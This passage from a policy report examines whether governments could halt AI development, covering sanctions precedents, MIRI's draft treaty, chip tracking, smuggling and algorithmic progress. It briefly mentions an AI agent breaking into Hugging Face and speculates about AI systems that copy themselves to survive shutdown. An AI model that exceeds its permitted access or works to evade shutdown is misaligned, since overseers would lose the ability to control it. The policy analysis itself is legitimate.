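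The ban did not fully work inside China either. Reported Chinese mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September, about 22 per cent of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. If so, the two months of apparent success were partly an error in the data.

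After China banned Bitcoin mining, underground miners used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. To find them, officials looked for unusual power consumption and internet addresses linked to mining, and some provinces charged miners more for electricity as a penalty, according to Forkast's *China banned Bitcoin mining, became No. 2 Bitcoin miner*. Four years later, the ban was still in force and China had 14 per cent of the world's hashrate, the third-largest share, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*.

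China's ban greatly reduced the country's share of Bitcoin mining, which may have been enough for officials worried about electricity and financial risk at home. But as a way of stopping Bitcoin, it had failed by the end of the year.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of self-executing contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Users pay a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, so an observer cannot easily match the deposit to the withdrawal. The more people use a pool, the better it hides each of them. In 2020 the developers and more than 1,100 volunteers took part in a procedure that made it permanently impossible for anyone to change or delete the pool contracts.

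On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that it had helped to launder more than $7 billion. North Korean hackers were among its users. Americans could no longer legally deal with it, but its smart contracts kept running.

Use still collapsed. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, estimates that transactions fell by about 72 per cent. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a fall of more than 90 per cent within a month on each of three blockchains, and attributes it to the companies and people around the software. Wallet makers disabled the interface or displayed warnings, some firms that pass transactions to the network refused to carry those involving the software, and prominent developers distanced themselves from it.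 As large depositors left, the pools gave everyone else less privacy, so more people left.

The New York study also found signs of resilience. The value held in every pool except the largest later rose above its pre-sanctions level. Tornado Cash transactions still reached the ledger because some of the specialists who assemble Ethereum's blocks continued to include them. But few did so, and several large ones stopped after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two specialists then built more than half of the blocks that still contained Tornado Cash transactions.

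Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the president block foreigners' "property". Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody can own a contract that nobody can alter, remove or keep others from using. He also noted that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from retrieving their money. His reasoning does not protect contracts that a developer can still disconnect, and he suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court.

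Researchers disagree about how far use of Tornado Cash has recovered. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no rebound, but their data end in June 2025, three months after the delisting. *The TOP Takeover*, by the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tornado Cash's share of all cryptocurrency mixing peaked near 59 per cent before the sanctions, fell to about 16 per cent and was above 40 per cent by late 2025. Cambridge researchers put it at only about a quarter of mixer transactions in 2025, behind a rival called Railgun, according to NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*. The Cambridge researchers also concluded that the sanctions had been better at driving out ordinary users than criminals. On 23 July 2026 one thief put $44 million through Tornado Cash in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest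 Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

### Who has something to lose

These cases, including driverless cars, trading and Emotet, suggest that governments succeed when they can find an operator, a permit or a physical site. They get partial or temporary results when copies run on many machines in many countries.

The other two cases fit this pattern less well. Bitcoin mines are physical sites full of machines that use a lot of electricity, and China's government has unusually strong control over its territory, yet mining survived there. Tornado Cash had no physical site, and nobody could switch off its pools, but a legal notice suppressed most of its use for more than two years.

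A better predictor may be whether the people who keep a system going have something to lose. Cruise needed its permits, and trading firms need their licences. The wallet makers who dropped Tornado Cash were legitimate businesses that feared prosecution. By contrast, Emotet's operators were already criminals, and many Chinese miners could move their machines abroad. If this predictor holds, a government should have more success restraining a leaked AI model when companies hold the copies than when criminals or a hostile state do.

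The sanctions on Tornado Cash are probably a poor guide to what would happen with a downloaded model. A mixer hides each user's transactions among those of other users, so scaring most of them away makes it less effective for those who stay, whereas a downloaded model works just as well however few people use it.

Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened. A botnet that never came back, for example, would attract less attention than Emotet.

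The comparison probably understates what governments could do about frontier AI. Emotet ran on ordinary computers, and miners can work in small groups because each guess is independent. The chips that train a frontier model must constantly exchange data, so training is much harder to scatter or hide. Running a finished model, however, is closer to mining. Governments also had no reason to use their most drastic powers against the five systems, since none threatened a state's survival.

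On the other hand, none of the earlier systems could adapt to a shutdown attempt. Emotet's malware altered its own code to avoid antivirus programs, but only in ways its authors had programmed, and Tornado Cash's pools cannot change at all. People had to adapt instead, which took almost ten months for Emotet's operators and about six for the Bitcoin network. An AI system that could copy itself and plan its own recovery might need far less time.

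## What would it take to halt AI development everywhere?

If training stopped in only some countries, AI developers could move to others, as China's Bitcoin miners did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that a worldwide halt would also have to last for years or longer.

The most detailed plan for a halt is the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as does Barnett. MIRI believes that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) would probably lead to catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of an agreement to prevent this, and the draft's numbers are best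 guesses.

The draft is a useful benchmark even for people who reject MIRI's forecast, because it describes the abilities governments would need to carry out a halt. If they permanently lost any of the essential ones, this kind of halt would no longer be possible.

### The draft agreement

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill, and a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a low figure in case better methods make it possible to build a dangerous model with less training.

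A developer would need permission for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to disclose its code, training data and expected computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission. An international technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as driverless cars and medicine.

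Existing models would have a separate limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have downloadable weights, so Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. To prevent large modifications, the draft would instead ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. As worded, this limit applies to each run, so a developer might try several smaller runs in succession. Inspectors would still have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

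To prevent secret training, the draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, while a cluster of 10,000 would reach 10²⁴ in about 28 hours. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into shared sites that their owners would use remotely.

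Countries would have 120 days to register all these clusters and gather them into declared sites, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's timetable for finding them. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest only by the end of the second year. The slower timetable seems reasonable, because a cluster of each size would need roughly that long to do the banned amount of training. It would work only if governments can still find the chips.

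Monitors would track new AI chips from the factory to a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Members could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and quickly train a dangerous model.

Limits on computing power would not be enough if developers kept finding ways to do more with each operation. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. The research restrictions would probably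 still be the hardest part of the agreement to verify. A few people pursuing an alternative to today's methods might need only ordinary computers, and intelligence agencies could easily miss them.

The United States and China would each check the other's compliance, using its own intelligence and everything the technical body collected. If there was credible evidence of a hidden site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and because its first two members would be the United States and China, either could, as drafted, veto an inspection of its own territory.

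The draft's harsher remedy would let a member with credible evidence of a violation take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The member would not need prior approval, but the council would review the action afterwards. Using this remedy in place of an inspection would be dangerous between two nuclear powers.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice. Before it left, it would have to hand over or disable its monitored clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

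### Why the plan leaves existing models running

Scher and colleagues focus on training because it is easier to check than inference. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables that allowed inference but made large-scale training impractical. To find out whether a running model was doing something dangerous, they would have to examine what people used it for, which is much more intrusive. Leaving inference alone also gives countries a reason to join, since they could keep using the AI services they already have.

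The plan works only if no existing model is too dangerous to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, a ban on new training would come too late, and governments would also have to control inference. A model that could automate much of AI research would be a particular problem because it could find more efficient methods that made up for the limits on hardware.

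Developers have trained far more capable models since August 2025. A ban on new training would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had already trained its model. That breach was far less severe than the catastrophes the draft is meant to prevent, but governments would need to test the premise again before relying on it.

### Could a coalition enforce a halt?

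An obvious objection is that countries outside the agreement would keep developing AI and overtake those inside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI replies that a halt does not need every country to join if the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,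 even a technologically advanced country would probably need over a decade to replicate this supply chain.

Countries outside the coalition would keep the chips they already had, but these would wear out or become obsolete. They could not rent the coalition's chips for banned training, because monitors would check how those chips were used. Members would also forbid their citizens to help prohibited projects anywhere. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted purposes. Those that stayed out would face trade restrictions, and sabotage if they pursued superintelligence.

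MIRI acknowledges several ways outsiders could still undermine a halt. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who emigrated could greatly help a foreign project. Members might secretly move research abroad. Companies would have a reason to lobby against joining, because competitors outside the agreement could undercut them. A member that doubted the coalition could stop a rogue project might leave and join the race. Better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though MIRI thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

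The coalition argument is convincing for countries with few chips but much weaker for those that already have many, whose membership MIRI itself calls vital. China is building its own chip supply chain, so a coalition without China would have far less leverage. Taiwan's disputed status poses a diplomatic problem. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

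MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a country that defies such a treaty. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. By MIRI's reasoning, one comparable failure with superintelligence could be fatal for everyone. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) discusses the shortcomings of the non-proliferation analogy and instead compares the agreement to a military alliance in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat.

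### What exists and what is only a design

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could help with a halt and grades how ready the technology is for each. It rates readiness as high for 15, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. These include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and verifiably shutting down chip factories. Another 12, such as gathering chips into declared data centres and securing model weights against theft, would take significant work to put into practice. The other eight, including chips that can reliably report their location or enforce limits on their own use, lack working prototypes.

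A high grade does not mean that any government is using the measure. Nobody is verifiably shutting down chip factories, for example. The grades also leave out politics, which may be the larger obstacle.

Barnett and colleagues also compare five plans for restricting AI. The simplest is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could check compliance with satellite images and electricity data, without monitoring how existing chips were used. But a moratorium would leave those chips in place, and in 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue because they value the permitted uses of AI. They accept that a country breaking their agreement could then move faster than if it had to build its own chip industry.

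Another of the five plans assumes that governments act only after AI has caused substantial harm. This may be the most realistic political assumption, but it makes the technical task harder, because authorities would first have to end the emergency and might then need to restrict inference as well as training.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Like the Scher agreement, it would track chips and restrict their production and sale. The main difference is that it relies more on limits built into the hardware, which would block banned training runs. The paper describes five such mechanisms.

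| Mechanism | How it would work | Research needed, as of 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | A tamper-proof processor checks everything the AI chip does | Several years | Needs new or modified chips |
| FLOP caps | The chip stops after a set amount of computation | Several years | Users could split a large run into small ones |
| Offline licensing | The chip needs a new licence when its allowance runs out | Up to a year | Skilled attackers could alter the chip's software or forge a licence |
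| Fixed sets | Limits on connections stop chips from forming large clusters | Less than a year | Training across scattered sites can partly get around it |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the weights, so the model runs only on approved hardware | One to five years | The developer could still misuse the model |

The mechanisms that could be ready soonest are also the easiest to get around. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that Google DeepMind researchers found a way to spread large-scale training across sites while exchanging about a hundredth as much data as before, with similar results. This weakens fixed sets and casts doubt on the slow cables that Scher and colleagues suggest for separating inference from training. Their draft would ban further research of this kind, but DeepMind has already published its method.

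Scher and colleagues would therefore start with human inspectors and switch to controls built into the chips once these became reliable. Drawing on a 2024 estimate, they expected the controls to take another two to five years to develop, and adding them to existing chips might then take one or two more.

Inspection on this scale has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Governments already have spy satellites, export controls on chips and access to chip companies' sales records. The executive council, the technical body and the ban are still only proposals. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement is missing, and Al Ramiah and colleagues don't claim that it exists for theirs.

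## How long can governments know where the AI chips are?

Governments can find the largest AI data centres, and will probably be able to for as long as frontier training needs buildings of that size. They know much less about where smaller groups of chips are. The proposed Scher agreement would have countries register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, but the US government has already lost track of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips.

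Even so, hardware is governments' strongest point of control. Weights and training methods are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and running many of them takes a lot of electricity.

### Few factories, few owners

New chips are the easiest to track, because nearly all of them depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Each ASML machine is the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons, according to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a country could hardly acquire one unnoticed. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and comes from only a few suppliers. Barnett says someone might invent a way to make AI chips without such huge factories, but thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

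China's own supply of AI chips is still small. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data on AI hardware from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But even 1 per cent of Nvidia's output is a lot of chips, and an American tracking scheme would not cover them.

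Most AI chips already in use belong to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from companies like these. Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 per cent has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China and roughly 18 per cent to all other countries.

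These figures are in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. The largest site by this measure is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### What outsiders can see

Data centres on this scale are very hard to hide. Each AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. It also needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government could put the chips inside a mountain and generate power there, but according to the supplement, 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need about twenty.

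Researchers without access to secret intelligence have found many of these sites using company announcements, news reports, building permits and commercial satellite images. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. They included a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

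More than half of the world's computing power was therefore somewhere else. Only three of the 86 sites were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites, but small clusters are hard even for them to find, because 16 chips use only as much electricity as 16 homes, which an office building or a small factory could easily hide.

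### How chips leave the official record

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers reached this figure by estimating the trade in two ways. First, they added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations as having left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. These results are encouragingly close, but both methods assume that journalists and prosecutors saw a representative part of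 the trade. The largest uncertainty is how much diversion goes undetected. The researchers assumed that authorities and reporters had noticed somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent of all diversion.

Chips can be hard to account for after they are sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has established where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

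Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, but the group examined only six months of government records and considers its total almost certainly too low. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with his company's chips into China.

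The United States doesn't know where smuggled chips are, but the Chinese government could probably find many of those in China if it had agreed to a halt. Reselling them is legal there, and the state could look for them through electricity companies. It would be harder for China to convince the United States that it had found them all. Either country might also want to keep some chips in military sites that it would not open to foreign inspectors. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

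Legal sales spread chips too. The fifth-largest AI data centre by power is now in Johor, Malaysia, and Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Washington still allows some H200 chips, a faster successor to the H100, to be sold to China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia has since stopped selling them in China. An export ban keeps chips out of the legal trade but gives smugglers more customers.

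### Why the number matters more than the share

A government that has tracked 99 per cent of the world's AI chips may still have missed enough to train a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could complete in a little under four months. If the world has one million H100s and 5 per cent are untracked, those 50,000 chips are enough for five such runs at once. If the world has 20 million and 1 per cent are untracked, those 200,000 chips are enough for twenty, four times as many, even though the untracked share is one-fifth as large.

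The real figures follow the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which was only about 3 per cent of the world total but roughly as many as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. The 10,000 in the example would be 1.5 per cent of the smuggled total.

Similarly, ownership of computing power can become more concentrated even as smaller owners acquire more of it. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the share of the world's AI computing power owned by companies outside the top five fell from 37 to 29 per cent. If the total grew about 2.5-fold a year over that period, as sales have, these smaller owners still ended up with nearly four times as much computing power as they started with. Many of them are well-known companies that a government could ask about their chips. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a significant minority of the world's computing power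 in the category "Other", and its estimates exclude smuggled chips.

Better training methods are also reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, so a stockpile too small for one today could be large enough later.

### Training across scattered sites

Untracked chips are most useful together in one place, because ordinary training needs constant, very fast communication between chips. Distributed training spreads one run over several sites. In the most common method, each site trains its own complete copy of the model for many steps. The sites then share a compressed record of how their weights have changed, average the changes and continue from the result. Because the sites communicate less often, an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

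The American start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers described it as the largest run of its kind. By the same rule, it used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the Scher agreement's limit and about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest frontier runs had passed by 2025.

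The later run came 16 months after the earlier one and was about eight times as large. If growth continued at that rate, a run over the internet would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 2029. However, two runs are a very weak basis for a forecast. Their developers also recruited participants openly, and a secret project would have fewer people and chips to draw on.

Memory is one obstacle. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, not much more than the weights of a leading downloadable model take up, and training needs several times as much memory as the weights. Developers could divide a model between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange far more data. This is why Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters.

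Coordinating many small sites is also difficult. A project that wanted 10,000 H100s in clusters of no more than 16 would need 625 sites, even if scattering the chips didn't reduce efficiency. In practice it does, because slow or failed connections hold up the other sites, and averaging model updates tends to work less well with more sites. Barnett proposes that internet providers look for the traffic patterns of such a run, though skilled operators might disguise them. A project with a few dozen hidden clusters of several hundred chips each may be the greater danger.

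### Chips that report where they are

Governments could use a chip's own replies to check its location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the method can show that a chip is still near Singapore, say, but not which building it is in. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine.

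The US Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Location signals are one option, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also lists periodic inspections and certificates from American companies that their chips are accounted for.

Congress has not yet passed the bill, but it is close. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. This one would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chip-making machines.

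The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A later announcement by Nvidia supports his account. On 30 November, the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

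Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. A company that knew the date could return its chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, and Megaspeed's missing chips show that counting chips matters. The same version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, and calls only for techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law.

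The bill also covers less than a halt would require. It applies only to chips abroad, while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The mechanisms it names also would not stop a chip from working. A smuggler who disconnected a chip from the internet would reveal that it was missing but could keep using it. Barnett therefore wants new chips to work only if their location can be securely verified, with a mechanism that the owner cannot turn off.

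### Licences, and who holds the keys

A chip with a renewable operating licence, like those in the Compute Pause Button proposal, would stop by itself when its allowance ran out. An approved authority, such as a government or an international body, would digitally sign each new licence. The authority could stop a smuggled chip by refusing to renew its licence, even without knowing where the chip was. This would give a government trying to stop AI systems much more power than knowing a chip's location would.

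Requiring chips to renew their licenses would also create a new target for attackers. Anyone who stole the authority's signing keys could license smuggled chips indefinitely, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down chips that hospitals, banks or armed forces relied on. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building off-switches into chips would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

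Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the security problem is real. Longer licences would keep chips running for longer after an attack on the licensing authority, but would also let stolen chips run for longer. Requiring both the US and Chinese governments to sign each licence would make it harder for either to license a secret project, but each could then shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Location reporting carries less of this risk as long as chips keep working when a report fails, which they would not do under Barnett's version.

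Governments could avoid some of these problems by limiting who can buy chips. Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases, so that they rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep chips where inspectors could find them, but it would make universities and smaller companies more dependent on a few cloud firms. Knowing where the chips are would not by itself reveal what customers were using them for. Current American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips outside China, although the AI Overwatch Act targets this practice. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

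### How long older chips would remain

Controls built into new chips would not affect those already sold, whose share of the world's computing power would shrink as new chips were added. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock keeps growing at the same rate and every new chip has the controls, chips without them would make up half of the world's computing power after nine months, 16 per cent after two years and 6 per cent after three.

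Replacement would be much slower if the boom ended. If sales held steady at their present level and no old chips were retired, new ones would take nearly ten years to make up 90 per cent of the total. A halt that capped chip production would therefore also delay the spread of the controls meant to enforce the halt.

If reliable controls take the two to five years that Scher and colleagues expected in 2025, the first chips to have them might arrive between late 2027 and late 2030. At the current rate of growth, those chips would reach 90 per cent of the world's computing power between mid-2030 and mid-2033. Older chips would still exist. Judging by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it would have around 50 million by now if the stock has grown as fast as sales. If 1 per cent of those escaped registration and still worked,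 there would be 500,000 unregistered H100-equivalents. Governments would have to look for them much as they do now, using sales records, electricity data and inspections, or persuade their owners to install tracking software.

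## How fast does algorithmic progress undo limits on computing power?

Estimates of how quickly algorithmic progress lowers the computation needed for a given capability vary from less than 2-fold a year to about 60-fold a year. A limit on computing power might hold for well over a decade at the slowest rate, but could fail within two years at the fastest.

Barnett describes two ways algorithmic progress would undermine a halt. Once developers can train a dangerous model with less computation than the law allows, governments have to lower the legal threshold. As the computation required falls further, developers can train the model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has both problems, since it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the computation required fell 3-fold a year, inspectors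 would have to lower the cluster limit to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same level of assurance. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

### When 16 chips are enough

Let D be the computation that a dangerous model needs with today's methods, and B the computation that an unmonitored cluster can do in a year. If better methods divide the requirement by g every year, then after t years it is D/gᵗ. The cluster can train the model once the requirement has fallen to B, which happens when

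t = ln(D/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10²² FLOP, so B, the amount they would do in a year, is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knows D, but this example assumes it is 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest frontier runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. The cluster would therefore need to do 2,000 times as much computing in a year. Better methods would close that gap in 6.9 years at g = 3, 3.3 years at g = 10 and 1.9 years at g = 60.

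| Assumed D (FLOP) | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10²⁶ | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁷ | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 10²⁸ | 9.0 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

A tenfold error in D changes the answer by about two years if g is 3 and by one year if g is 10. Mistaking a g of 10 for a g of 3 changes it more, at least when D is 10²⁷.

The formula gives the date when a year-long run could start, so the model would arrive up to a year later. But a secret project might have more than 16 chips. With 1,000 hidden H100s, the wait shrinks to 3.2 years at g = 3 and 1.5 years at g = 10. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might have to come down to eight H100s. Halving the limit would lengthen the wait by less than eight months at g = 3 and less than four at g = 10.

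### Why one estimate is 3 and another is 60

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers fitted a statistical model relating each language model's size and amount of training data to how well it predicted text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

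The study covered only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. It left out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of the training computation used for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an index of ten tests. For each of twelve score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. On a weighted average of the twelve lines, the computation needed to reach a given score falls 60-fold each year, while on the median line it falls 16-fold.

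These lines are very noisy. The slowest falls 2-fold each year and the fastest about 30,000-fold, and each is based on at most eight record-setting models. A commenter on Scher's post argued that two models distorted the results, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of computing power. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer estimate. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

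The two estimates also measure different things. Frontier progress is how much more the leading developers can do with a given amount of computation as methods improve. Catch-up is how much less computation a follower needs to match something a leader has already done. Scher measured catch-up, which is usually faster because a follower knows the result is possible and may be able to copy the method.

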